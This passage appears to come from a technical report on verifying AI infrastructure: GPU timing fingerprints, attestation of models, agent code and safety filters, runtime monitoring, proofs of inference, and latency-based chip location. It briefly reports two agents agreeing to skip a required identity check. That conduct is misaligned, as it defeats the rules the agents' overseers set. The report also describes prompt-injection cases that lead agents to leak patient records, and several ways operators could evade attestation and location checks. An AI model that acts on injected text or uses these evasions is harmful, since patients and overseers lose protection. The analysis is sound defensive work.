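The program takes a random number, called a seed, that determines which thread on each multiprocessor joins the race and how long it waits before joining. Each chip therefore has a different fingerprint for each seed. Tee and Happel ran the program ten times on each of the 24 chips with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two by finding the closest stored fingerprint.

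| Runs used for each identification | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One | 98.8% | 97.3–99.5% |
| Two, keeping the closer match | 100% | 98.5–100% |

Guessing would have been right about 4% of the time, so H200s clearly differ in a way that software can measure. All the runs came from the same 24 chips, so the intervals describe how much the result might change with more runs but don't account for how much it might change with more chips.

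The test was also easier than a real check because every chip was already in the records, so the closest match always had a chance of being right. A hospital would also need to reject chips that nobody had recorded, so it would have to set a maximum distance for a match. Tee and Happel found that runs on the same chip occasionally differed a lot, so a strict limit would sometimes reject the right chip, while a loose one might accept a different chip.

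### Enrolment before sale

A fingerprint identifies a chip only if somebody recorded it earlier, when they knew which chip they had. A customer who measures a rented GPU can check later that it is still the same one, but if the provider supplied the wrong chip from the start, the check will still pass. Tee and Happel propose that, before the chips are sold, a trusted party run the program on each one with many random seeds and store the results. Later, a server would send the chip one of those seeds and compare the reply with the stored result.

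Like a nonce, the seed has to be new for each check, or the owner could move the chip to another country and leave an ordinary computer behind to replay an old reply. The seeds also have to be unpredictable and too numerous for the owner to try them all in advance. If the server uses the delay to estimate distance, the time the program takes matters as well.

Alpay and Alpay's map lacks this protection. It barely changes between measurements, which makes it a good fingerprint but also means a cheat could reuse an old copy. Their certificate contains hashes of the program, its settings and the results, but no nonce from the verifier.

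If every check uses a fresh seed, frequent checks require a long enrolment. One check a day for five years needs 1,826 seeds. At eight runs per seed and 2.9 seconds per run, as in Tee and Happel's test, enrolling one chip would take almost 12 hours. The hospital's rule requires a check every minute, so one year would need 525,600 seeds and 141 days of enrolment per chip. Fewer runs per seed would shorten enrolment but reduce accuracy, and the checks would still interrupt the GPU for about three seconds every minute.

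The stored replies must also stay secret, because anyone who copied them could answer the server's questions without the chip. A manufacturer's certificate doesn't need to be secret, because it contains only a public key.

### Scale, ageing and temperature

A method that separates 24 chips may fail with thousands, because the number of pairs it could confuse grows much faster than the number of chips. There are 276 pairs among 24 chips and 124,750 among 500. In *Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting*, Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz (2025) developed the race that Tee and Happel later improved. They tried it through a web browser on 500 devices, and it identified the right device 70% of the time. That is far above chance but far too low for deciding who may see patient records.

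The comparison isn't exact, because the two groups used different programs and hardware. Checking one claimed chip is also easier than searching through 500, since the server compares the reply with only one record. But an owner with thousands of H200s could look for the one that best matches the missing chip.

None of these GPU studies followed a chip for more than a few hours, while a data centre may use one for years. The nearest evidence on ageing comes from much simpler hardware. *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020) followed 16 Arduino boards for two years, using the pattern of ones and zeros that appears in their memory at power-up as a fingerprint. The number of bits that differed from the original record rose by 19.3%. The effect was smaller than accelerated tests at high temperature and voltage had predicted, and a checker could probably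 allow for it. It is unknown whether the order of a race on an H200 changes as slowly.

Heat and workload could cause trouble sooner. Alpay and Başaran ran an L40 at full load for an hour, at 63 °C, and the average latency of each multiprocessor hardly changed, but the finer details did. A classifier trained on an idle chip to recognise individual multiprocessors was right only 8.5% of the time on the same chip under load. Training it on data from the loaded chip restored its accuracy to 91.4%. Hohentanner and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable under various device conditions. Tee and Happel still have to test temperature, transport and power cycling, and they suggest enrolling each chip under a range of conditions if the fingerprints shift.

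### Simulating the chip

The approach fails if an owner can calculate the right reply without the chip. Building a simulator from general knowledge of the hardware looks difficult. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (2026) tested an older version of Accel-Sim, a public GPU simulator, scaled to resemble an H100. Its cycle counts were off by 36% on average for scientific programs and by 46% for matrix multiplication. The paper presents a new version that models features the old one lacked, but even an accurate simulator of the H100 model would not include the quirks of one particular chip.

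An owner has an easier option, which is to measure the chip thoroughly before moving it. Alpay and Başaran's map of one L40 has 142 × 256 = 36,352 entries, but a short formula reproduces most of it:

latency ≈ μ + a(multiprocessor) + b(memory slice)

Here μ is the overall average, *a* is a correction for each multiprocessor and *b* is a correction for each slice of the cache. The formula explains 87% of the variation. Adding one term that depends on both the multiprocessor and the slice raises this to 98%, and the full model needs only about 800 numbers.

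Predicting a race is harder than reproducing a map, because a tiny timing error can change the result. But an attacker would not need a perfect prediction, since the server has to tolerate some noise. The history of PUFs is also discouraging. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (2026) recounts how attackers kept learning to predict the responses even as designers added defences.

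Tee and Happel do not claim to have solved this. They expect that establishing a program's security would take repeated attacks and redesigns, and that the manufacturers' knowledge of the chips would help. They also suggest preparing several fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who has defeated the known ones might still face a new one. The trusted party would have to run the reserve programs before sale as well, because a program written later would have no stored replies to compare with.

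### Fingerprints and manufacturer keys

Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the chip. A given H200 has the same fingerprint whether it runs the hospital's approved model or another one. Alpay and Alpay state that their certificate does not prove the firmware's integrity.

Timing can reveal a little about software. Monfared and colleagues gave a GPU puzzles to solve while it was running a language model, and the puzzles took longer when the model was larger. The delay shows that the GPU is busy, but it doesn't identify the model.

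*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) goes further and uses timing to check code on an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU. Its program calculates a checksum of its own instructions while using as much of the GPU as possible. If somebody alters the program, the checksum comes out wrong or arrives late. Once the program has passed, it checks the code that the customer wants to run. The method needs a trusted verifier on the same machine, exact knowledge of the GPU's configuration, and a trustworthy GPU driver. The verifier runs inside SGX, an Intel trusted execution environment, so *SAGE* relies on Intel's protection in the CPU instead of a key in the GPU.

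| | Manufacturer's key | Timing fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs covered | Those that support confidential computing | Potentially any GPU that runs the customer's code |
| What the checker needs first | The manufacturer's root certificate | Secret records of that chip's replies |
| How the checker gets a fresh answer | The chip signs any new nonce | The server uses up one enrolled seed |
| Result | The signature is valid or invalid | A close match, with some risk of error |
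| How an owner could cheat | Extract the private key | Copy the records or predict the replies |
| Firmware | Signed measurements | No information |

The hospital should use signed evidence where the hardware provides it, because it needs to know about the software as well as the chip. A fingerprint could still help if an attacker extracted a chip's key and used it on another computer. The signatures would remain valid, but that computer could not easily reproduce the chip's fingerprint. The attacker could get around this by keeping the original chip running and forwarding each seed to it, unless the hospital could tell that the signature and the fingerprint came from the same machine.

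## Proving which model and agent software is running

When a hospital approves an agent, it approves a model, the code that runs the model, a system prompt, a set of tools and usually some safety filters. A change to any of these can affect what happens to a patient's file. Launch measurements usually don't cover the model or anything else loaded after launch, so software inside the confidential virtual machine has to hash those parts.

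### What the machine can hash

Most parts of an agent are files, which the machine can hash as it loads them. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a platform that measures the GPU, the agent's code, the models, any adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model), the user's input, the policy and the result. Omega stores the hashes it computes, so each new report requires hashing only what is new. Forough and colleagues count it among the more complete designs published so far.

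Weights take the longest to hash. In a test described below, hashing a 15-gigabyte model took about 27 seconds, and at that speed a 100-gigabyte model would take three minutes. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid this delay with authenticated encryption. It is a public draft from the US research organisation MITRE and two companies. The weights arrive encrypted, and decryption fails if anyone has altered them. A key server releases the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. Spina and colleagues regard this as equivalent to hashing at start-up. However, anyone who holds the key can encrypt a different model with it, so the hospital should make sure the operator doesn't hold the key, or ask for the digest that the draft recommends recording as evidence.

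The draft proposes checks for most of the other parts too.

| Part | How to measure it | What the measurement can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Hash, or authenticated decryption, plus the publisher's signature | Adapters that the software loads later |
| Inference and agent code | Hash of the packaged software, and of each program as it loads | Python code that the agent downloads or generates while running |
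| System prompt and filter rules | Hash of the configuration files | Text that the software adds for each request |
| Tools | Hash of each tool's code | Changes to a tool on another company's server |
| Sources of retrieved text | Signed list of permitted databases | New text in a permitted database |

A system can easily check the right components but check them weakly. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved values just before the model runs, and stops if any differ. But it is a simulation, its checks run in the same process as everything else, and the result is unsigned. It identifies a tool by its module and function name, so a tool with new code under an old name would presumably pass. It also does not repeat the check when the request later reaches agents in other organisations.

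### What changes after start-up

The effects of a prompt injection can outlast the session. If the hospital's agent saves a hidden instruction from a referral letter to its memory file, it may leak records the next day, even though its weights, code, prompt and tools still match their reference values. The agent's behaviour can also change without an attacker, for example when a supplier updates a drug database it consults.

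*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) explains why attestation reveals less about how an agent will behave than about how older software will. Measuring the code of a fixed, deterministic program amounts to measuring its behaviour, but an agent's next step depends on what it has read so far, so verifying the machine does not guarantee what the agent will do.

The machine could also hash the memory file and the retrieved documents, but the hospital would have nothing to compare those hashes with. Although the hospital can learn the approved model's hash in advance, nobody can know the hash of a memory file that the agent hasn't written yet. These hashes would help an investigator work out later what the agent had read, but they wouldn't help the hospital much in deciding whether to release records now.

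It is easier to establish which tools an agent has. Kurtz and Krawiecka speculate that the list of tools could be fixed at the start of a session and the tools' code included in the measurement. The report would then show that the agent had those tools and no others. Two acceptable tools can still be dangerous together, such as one that reads patient records and one that sends email. Ordinary code, rather than the model, also has to enforce the list. In an experiment that Kurtz and Krawiecka cite, two agents agreed to skip part of an identity check that their policy required, apparently because the model treated the policy as negotiable.

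### Evidence about a single answer

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that attests what a machine has done, not only what it has loaded. The system produces evidence that a particular operation on particular inputs gave a particular output. It covers eight operations: preprocessing a dataset, calculating statistics about it, linking two kinds of hash of the same dataset, training a model, modifying a model (by fine-tuning or quantization, for example), evaluating a model, answering a single query, and answering a query within a chat session.

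For a chat session, the steps are roughly these:

1. The customer sends a question and a challenge, which serves as a nonce.
2. A confidential virtual machine under Intel TDX loads the model and the earlier conversation, and hashes them along with the question.
3. The model produces an answer on an H100 GPU, and the virtual machine hashes the answer.
4. The virtual machine commits to the operation, the challenge and all the hashes in the free field of its report, and Intel's quoting enclave signs a quote.
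5. The customer, or an outside verifier, checks the signature and the challenge and compares the hashes with the expected values.

The GPU's attestation token is one of the measurements. The quote also covers the start of the encrypted session that links the virtual machine to the H100. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a formal model for attacks. They treated the virtual machine and its GPU as a single unit and did not model an operator reassigning the GPU. They also assumed that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works correctly, and excluded physical attacks and side channels, which leak information through things like timing.

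Training data needs a different kind of hash. Training programs often read records from disk in random order, and a register like a PCR would end with a different value each time. PAL\*M multiplies the hashes of the records instead:

dataset hash = *h*(record 1 ‖ 1) × *h*(record 2 ‖ 2) × … (mod *q*)

where *q* is a large prime. The product is the same in any order. With toy hashes of 12, 30 and 7 and *q* = 97, for example, it is always 95. Because each hash includes the record's position, an operator who swaps two records on the disk changes the product.

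The table gives some of the measured times. The baseline runs already used TDX, so the difference is the cost of PAL\*M alone.

| Operation | Baseline | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single inference, Llama 3.1 8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Session of 50 prompts, same model | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| Quantization, same model | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 5% |
| Fine-tuning, same model, data on disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
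| Preprocessing a dataset on disk | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11% for common operations. Their percentages are lower than the table's because they divide the extra time by the total time instead of the baseline time.

In the inference tests, hashing took nearly all the extra time, and producing the signed evidence took about a second. A server that keeps the approved model in protected memory could therefore hash it once and still give the hospital a new quote every minute. The hospital could also combine proofs. An evaluation proof would show that a model with a certain hash reached a certain score, and a session proof would show that the same model answered the hospital's question.

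### Proving that a safety filter ran

Some developers will not let customers see an agent's prompts and code, so the hospital could not check what the hashes stood for. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, therefore measure only the filter. A public wrapper program contains an open-source filter, or guardrail, and controls every message to and from the agent. The wrapper starts inside a trusted execution environment, which measures it. Only then does the developer load the private agent. For each response, the environment signs the wrapper's measurement together with

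*d* = H(request ‖ response)

The user works out the expected measurement from the wrapper's published code, recalculates *d* from the two texts and checks the signature. If everything matches, the response came through the measured wrapper, and the user has learned nothing about the agent's code.

Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, where the user has to trust Amazon's hypervisor. Verification caught altered filter code in all 10 trials, and altered evidence or responses in all 200. The filters and the agent took 25–38% longer inside the enclave than outside it. Signing added about 0.1 seconds, and the user's check took 5 milliseconds. The enclave needed a machine with more memory, which cost 19 cents an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary one.

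Jin and colleagues warn that this kind of proof does not show that an agent is safe. Llama Guard 3, one of their filters, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can also practise against it until harmful answers get through. If the private agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the wrapper, so they suggest restricting the private part to prompts.

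The prototype has another gap because the wrapper reached Llama Guard through OpenRouter, the marketplace where Parikh found a provider apparently selling one model under another's name. The evidence therefore shows that the wrapper requested a check, but not which model performed it. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such outside services. The hospital would have another reason to object, since patient data would leave the protected machine.

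### Checking again while the agent works

Spina and colleagues would have machines go on producing evidence after they start. They divide the evidence into three layers.

| Layer | What the verifier wants to know | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whether the hardware is genuine and booted approved firmware | Signed CPU and GPU reports, boot measurements |
| Image | Whether the loaded software is the approved software | Hashes and signatures of programs, models, prompts and filter rules |
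| Runtime | Whether anything has changed since, and whether the software behaves as expected | Repeated hashes of kernel tables, lists of new programs and network connections |

If any layer fails, the whole machine fails, and a key server can then withdraw the keys the agent needs to read data. The runtime layer can also return an alert, which leaves access in place while the operator learns what normal behaviour looks like. By default the machine collects new runtime evidence every 60 seconds, and the recommended maximum time without new evidence is two intervals. The hospital's one-minute rule would need a shorter interval or an immediate check on request, which the draft also recommends.

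The checking program runs inside or next to the protected machine and sends out only a signed verdict. This keeps private data local and saves bandwidth, but the hospital can't examine the evidence itself. Spina and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the checking program's own policy.

For AI systems, the runtime layer checks for connections to databases outside the signed list and for unexpected activity by the program that runs the model. It also allows for tools that detect drift in a model's answers, but the draft does not yet define the format of their evidence. The framework is not designed to detect prompt injection, and an agent that leaked records through a permitted connection could pass every check.

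*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem more directly with AEGIS, a system for shared research computers. Each job has a profile that lists the files the agent may read, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may start and how much data it may send. A probe in the kernel records six kinds of request to the operating system, such as opening a file or making a connection. Every second, a collector signs the record and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. If the agent breaks a rule, AEGIS can slow, isolate, suspend or end the job.

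Li and colleagues tested four attacks. Three hid instructions, one in a shared data file, one in temporary files on a shared machine, and one in the output of a compromised tool. In the fourth, several agents cooperated to smuggle data out. AEGIS detected each attack in all three trials, after a median of about 500 milliseconds. The delay was half the reporting interval because the researchers launched the attacks midway through it, and it rose to five seconds with a ten-second interval. Between 50 and 519 bytes had leaked before detection, enough for a few patients' names and diagnoses. Three other defences each detected two of the four attacks, and a fourth detected none.

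AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. The researchers also wrote the attacks themselves. In a controlled version of the experiment, AEGIS caught the compromised tool only when an optional list of known attack patterns, which is off by default, was turned on. A profile can also be too permissive, because a hijacked agent breaks no rule if it opens only permitted files, contacts only permitted addresses and stays within its data limit.

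AEGIS also assumes that the kernel and the collector are trustworthy. On the hospital's rented server, the operator could alter both. The hospital would need to run them inside a confidential virtual machine whose launch measurement covers both.

### Why running the model again is not enough

A customer who has the weights could more simply run the same prompt and compare the answers, but two honest runs can give different answers. Language models usually pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities they have calculated. If the provider reveals the seed of its random number generator, the customer can repeat the same draws. For example, if the model gives "stable" a probability of 0.6 and "serious" 0.4, a draw of 0.35 selects "stable" in both runs.

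Rounding makes even this unreliable. Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, notes that a model's results vary with the GPU code, the order of operations and the batch of requests that the server handles together. If the probability of "stable" is 0.60001 in one run and 0.59999 in the other, a draw of 0.6 selects different words, and the rest of the answer may differ too.

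*TOPLOC* allows for such differences. The provider saves a code derived from the model's internal activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker recalculates the activations and accepts a close match. In tests on several types of GPU, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. However, the checker needs the weights, and Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that customers of a closed model don't have the weights, the hidden prompt or the seed.

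### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

With a cryptographic proof of inference, a customer can check an answer without holding the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights *W* without listing them. It then proves that its answer *y* satisfies

*y* = F(*W*, *x*, *r*)

where *x* is the prompt, *r* is the random seed and F is the exact calculation that the model performs.

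Solberg's system, Sable, proves which model ran, for open models with about 30 billion parameters. It uses only whole numbers, so every rounding step has one correct result. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost about 6.4 cents. That proof is 135 mebibytes, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Sable's proofs took 41 to 50 times as long to generate as the calculation itself.

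The whole-number model and the usual 16-bit version had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions, so a provider could prove its answers only if it served the whole-number version. Sable also doesn't hide the weights, and a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights. Solberg describes proofs of about 19 megabytes for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. By default, however, each proof checks only one token of the answer. According to Song, FlashProve's proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary server with eight H100s takes to process the prompt.

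Checking only samples of the calculation takes much less time than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for a full proof of Llama-2-7B with zkLLM, an earlier system. The paper's method commits to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. A provider that cheats in only a small part of the calculation is more likely to go undetected. Song's system samples blocks of the ordinary floating-point calculation and accepts normal rounding errors, so the provider doesn't have to serve a whole-number model. At the system's default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation and still pass.

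None of these proofs would keep patient records from the operator, who needs the prompt to calculate the answer. Song states that a proof shows the provider has a valid record of the calculation but doesn't show which GPU performed it, so the hospital would still not know whether its data had stayed in the EU.

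## Proving where the hardware is

The hospital releases records only to machines inside the European Union, but none of the signed evidence described so far contains a location. An outsider's best evidence is the time a signal takes to reach the machine and come back. Nothing travels faster than light, so a machine that answers quickly enough must be close to the sender.

### Labels, addresses and satellites

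The region name that software can look up on a rented server is only the cloud provider's claim. A large provider has a reputation to protect, so the name is probably right, but a small reseller can give a server any region name it likes.

An IP address, the number that routes internet traffic to a machine, doesn't contain a location either. Some companies sell databases that match addresses to places. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues estimated the locations of 2,269 proxy servers from ping times. They note that these databases tend to agree with whatever location the proxy's operator advertises, and that there have been many reports of serious errors. An operator can also keep an address in Frankfurt and forward all its traffic to a server on another continent.

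GPS is far more precise, but satellite signals are weak indoors, and whoever controls the building can feed a receiver false ones. The receiver also sends its position through the operator's network, and the hospital has no independent way to check it.

### The distance bound

Suppose that a landmark server, a server at a known place, sends the chip a nonce and times the reply. In that time the signal has gone out and come back, so the chip can be no further away than half the distance the signal could have covered:

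r = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The chip is somewhere inside a disk of radius r around the landmark. Its true distance is usually much less than r, because cables take detours and the machines at both ends need time to process the message.

The result depends on the speed. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km in ordinary glass fibre. When Alpay and Alpay tested the location of a rented B200, the nearest measuring device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds:

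- at the speed of light in fibre, r = ½ × 0.79 × 200 = 79 km
- at the full speed of light, r = ½ × 0.79 × 300 ≈ 118 km

Alpay and Alpay use the fibre speed, which is reasonable for ordinary internet traffic. But signals travel at nearly the full speed of light over a radio link or through hollow fibre, and a cheating operator could install either. Only the 118 km limit holds regardless of the operator's equipment.

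With several landmarks, the chip must be where all the disks overlap. A claimed site is false if it lies outside even one disk. If two disks don't overlap, either a measurement is wrong or a landmark is not where its owner says it is.

Commercial geolocation often converts the same timings into likely distances. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (2019) identifies this conversion as the main source of error, and reports that an attacker who can both lengthen and shorten the measured delays can shift the result to within a few tens of kilometres of a chosen place. The distance bound needs no such conversion. An operator can enlarge the disk by delaying the reply, but can't make it too small to contain the chip, provided that only the chip could have produced the reply.

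### Tests on rented GPUs

Alpay and Alpay began with a machine whose provider said it was in Sofia. They obtained round-trip times between the machine and 30 of 48 landmarks. The tightest disk had a radius of 3,168 km, from a round trip of almost 32 milliseconds. They report that the disks still ruled out 9 of 11 false sites. Sydney was 13,191 km outside one of the disks and New York was 3,158 km outside, but Reykjavik, about 3,700 km from Sofia, was not ruled out.

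Alpay and Alpay ruled out Reykjavik using the network's Bulgarian ownership and the location of the nearest server of Cloudflare, which delivers web pages from many cities. This evidence suggests Bulgaria but doesn't limit how far away the machine could be. The rented machine also appears to have done the timing itself in this test, and a dishonest provider could have altered its clock.

For the B200, they timed the replies from outside instead, using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices called probes, many of them in volunteers' homes and offices. The B200 didn't answer ordinary pings, so the probes contacted an open port. Of the 169 probes that got an answer, one reported a reply in less than a millisecond, though its registered location was too far away for that to be possible. Alpay and Alpay discarded it, presumably because the registered location was wrong. The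 other 168 placed the B200 within 44 km of the data centre the provider had named and ruled out all 11 false sites.

The B200 could be at most 79 km from the nearest probe, if its reply travelled at fibre speed. The 44 km figure appears to be the distance between the provider's claimed site and the position that best fitted all the disks. It indicates how well the claim and the estimate agreed, but the chip could have been anywhere the disks overlapped, including places more than 44 km from the claimed site.

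Precision depends mostly on the distance to the nearest landmark. A similar test of a V100 used 167 probes and placed the chip within 270 km of its declared site. The smallest disk had a radius of 298 km, or almost 450 km if signals are assumed to travel at the full speed of light.

### How close the landmark has to be

Most of the false sites that Alpay and Alpay list for the Sofia test are on other continents. The hospital's test is harder because it must rule out the nearest place outside the EU.

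Sofia is about 50 km from Serbia, which is outside the EU. The 3,168 km disk from the first test covers all of Serbia and several other non-EU countries, so it can't prove that the machine was in the EU. Alpay and Alpay don't say which city the B200 was in. If it was also in Sofia, with the nearest probe in the city centre, even the 79 km disk would cross the border. The other disks might have excluded the Serbian part, but Alpay and Alpay don't describe the shape of the overlap.

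If a landmark is a distance d from the nearest border, a reply proves that the chip is on the same side only if

round-trip time < 2d / speed of light

For three European cities, with approximate distances, the limits are as follows.

| Landmark | Nearest territory outside the EU | Distance | Longest round trip that proves an EU location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Switzerland | 250 km | 1.67 ms |
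| Dublin | Northern Ireland | 75 km | 0.50 ms |
| Sofia | Serbia | 50 km | 0.33 ms |

A reply in 0.79 milliseconds would therefore be enough for a landmark in Frankfurt but not for one in Dublin or Sofia.

An honest machine also has to be able to meet the limit. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location* describes a case where a real network takes 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre, six times as long as a straight fibre. With a limit of 6 milliseconds, the chip has to be within 100 km of the landmark. The limits in the table are much shorter, so the hospital would need a landmark in the same city as the data centre, or in the building itself. Somebody other than the operator would have to run the landmark, because the operator could otherwise determine the result by moving it.

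### Why a slow reply proves nothing

A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because an operator can hold back the reply from a chip in the next room for a full second. To show that a chip is not in a particular country, a regulator has to show that it is close enough to a landmark elsewhere that the disk of its possible locations doesn't touch that country.

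An owner who wants to hide a chip can therefore always prevent a precise result by slowing the replies or not replying. A regulator could still treat a missing reply or an unusually large disk as a reason to investigate. Alpay and Alpay conclude that enforcement needs honest landmarks near where the chips are supposed to be.

The hospital is in an easier position than the regulator because it can refuse to send records to any server that doesn't reply within the limit, whatever the reason. A busy network would sometimes make an honest server miss the limit, but the landmark can send ten nonces within a second and keep the fastest reply. This is safe because congestion can only add time.

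### Tying the reply to one chip

A distance bound applies to the machine that produced the reply, so an operator could leave a cheap computer in Frankfurt to answer the landmark and run the model on a GPU in another country.

The B200 test doesn't exclude this. The reply came through an open network port, which the host's ordinary software handles, and nothing in it depended on the GPU. Alpay and Alpay argue that their latency map rules this out because a stand-in could not reproduce the enrolled chip's map. But the timed reply didn't include the map, and since the map hardly changes, a stand-in could send a stored copy.

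A signed nonce solves the problem as long as the private key stays inside the chip. The Frankfurt stand-in can't sign, so it has to forward the nonce to the real chip and wait for the answer. The landmark times the whole exchange, so the disk it calculates still contains the real chip.

The landmark can't separate travelling time from calculating time, however, and each millisecond of calculation adds 150 km to the strict bound. In the tests of PAL\*M, the system that attests single answers, producing signed evidence took about a second. That would make r about 150,000 km, which is nearly four times the distance around the Earth. A full quote is useless for timing, but the hospital could combine a slow check with a fast one:

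1. The confidential virtual machine generates a key pair in its protected memory and puts a hash of the public key in the free field of its report.
2. The hospital checks the report, which can take as long as it needs.
3. A landmark near the data centre sends a fresh nonce, and the virtual machine signs it with the new key.
4. The landmark times the reply, checks the signature and calculates r.

With a fast signature algorithm, a modern processor can sign in less than a tenth of a millisecond, which adds at most 15 km. The result locates only the CPU, so the hospital still has to rely on the measured software to confirm that the GPU is attached to the same server.

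Distance-bounding protocols, which Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced in 1993, remove the signature from the timed part. The device first commits to a list of secret random bits. The checker then sends single bits, and the device answers each one immediately by combining it with the next secret bit. After the exchange, the device reveals its list and signs a record of what was sent and received. Each timed step is so simple that there is little room to pass off travel delay as calculating time. The owner must not be able to get the secret bits until the exchange is over, or they could give them to a stand-in device.

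#### The slack in a fingerprint

Tee and Happel developed their GPU fingerprint for location checks because someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key and install it in another device. Their server checks both the fingerprint and the total time. This ties the reply to the chip without a key, but each run takes about 2.9 seconds.

The server could subtract a constant running time, but variation makes the distance to the chip uncertain. Tee and Happel don't report how much the running time varies, but if it varied by 1%, the server would have to tolerate differences of 29 milliseconds. In that time, a signal in fibre can travel 2,900 km and back, so a chip that should be in Frankfurt could be in Moscow or Cairo and its reply would still arrive within the normal range.

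Tee and Happel add that an owner might make the program run faster, for instance by overclocking the chip (running it above its rated speed), and use the time saved to hide a longer signal path. Keeping the slack below 100 km would require predicting the running time to within one millisecond, or about 0.03%, on hardware the owner controls. A shorter program would help, but it would collect less information about the chip.

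### The 2024 proposal

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne made the case for timing AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an April 2024 report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They wanted to help the United States find out whether exported chips had ended up in countries where it doesn't allow them. They concluded that timing was much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for export controls. They recommended combining it with a central register that would show a regulator where each chip was supposed to be.

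*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how this could work. The manufacturer would update the firmware so that each chip could answer a landmark's nonce with its own secret key, and would set up landmark servers near the main clusters of data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, could then ask for a check at any time. The paper cites Brass and Aarne's estimates that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100.

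The method works only when a chip has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald note that smugglers could divert a chip during shipping or from a warehouse without the landmarks detecting it. The register would at least show that the chip had never reported from its intended site. They also warn that an owner could use unusually fast connections to make a chip appear to be somewhere else. This would work if the landmark's calculation uses typical internet speeds, but not if it uses the full speed of light. An attacker who took over a landmark could invent the times.

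### What CSET found

The most thorough recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. The report judges methods by whether an outsider can verify the result, how accurate it is, how well the method resists cheating, and whether the check can be repeated.

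Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Feldgoise told Tavenner that every other method fell short on security and that some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald separately rated the effectiveness of several similar methods.

| Method | How it locates a chip | CSET | Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit the site and check the chips | Qualifies | High |
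| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in the chips that an inspector chooses | Falls short | High |
| Video inspection | Staff or fixed cameras show the chips to an inspector | Falls short | Medium |
| Inventory software | A program keeps a list of the owner's chips | Falls short | Not rated |
| GPS | A receiver uses satellite signals | Falls short | Not rated |
| Network topology | The checker looks at which networks the chip connects to | Falls short | Not rated |
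| Timing | Landmark servers time the chip's replies | Qualifies | High |

The two assessments disagree about mail-in inspections. Avellar and Grunewald favour a deadline of 24 to 48 hours, so that an owner has little time to bring a chip back from another country. They accept that the owner could still send a replica or put the right serial number on a different chip.

Physical inspections can fail in the same way. In a 2026 case that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers. An inspector could guard against this by switching on a sample of the chips and having each one sign a nonce.

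Feldgoise and his colleagues simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of timing and physical inspections. According to Tavenner, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. This strongly favours timing, but it depends on the model's assumptions, including how often smugglers would manage to fool the landmarks. CSET calls the cost of a timing system feasible but not trivial. It recommends using inspections to follow up suspicious results, and having an independent body run the landmarks because chip sellers have an interest in the results.

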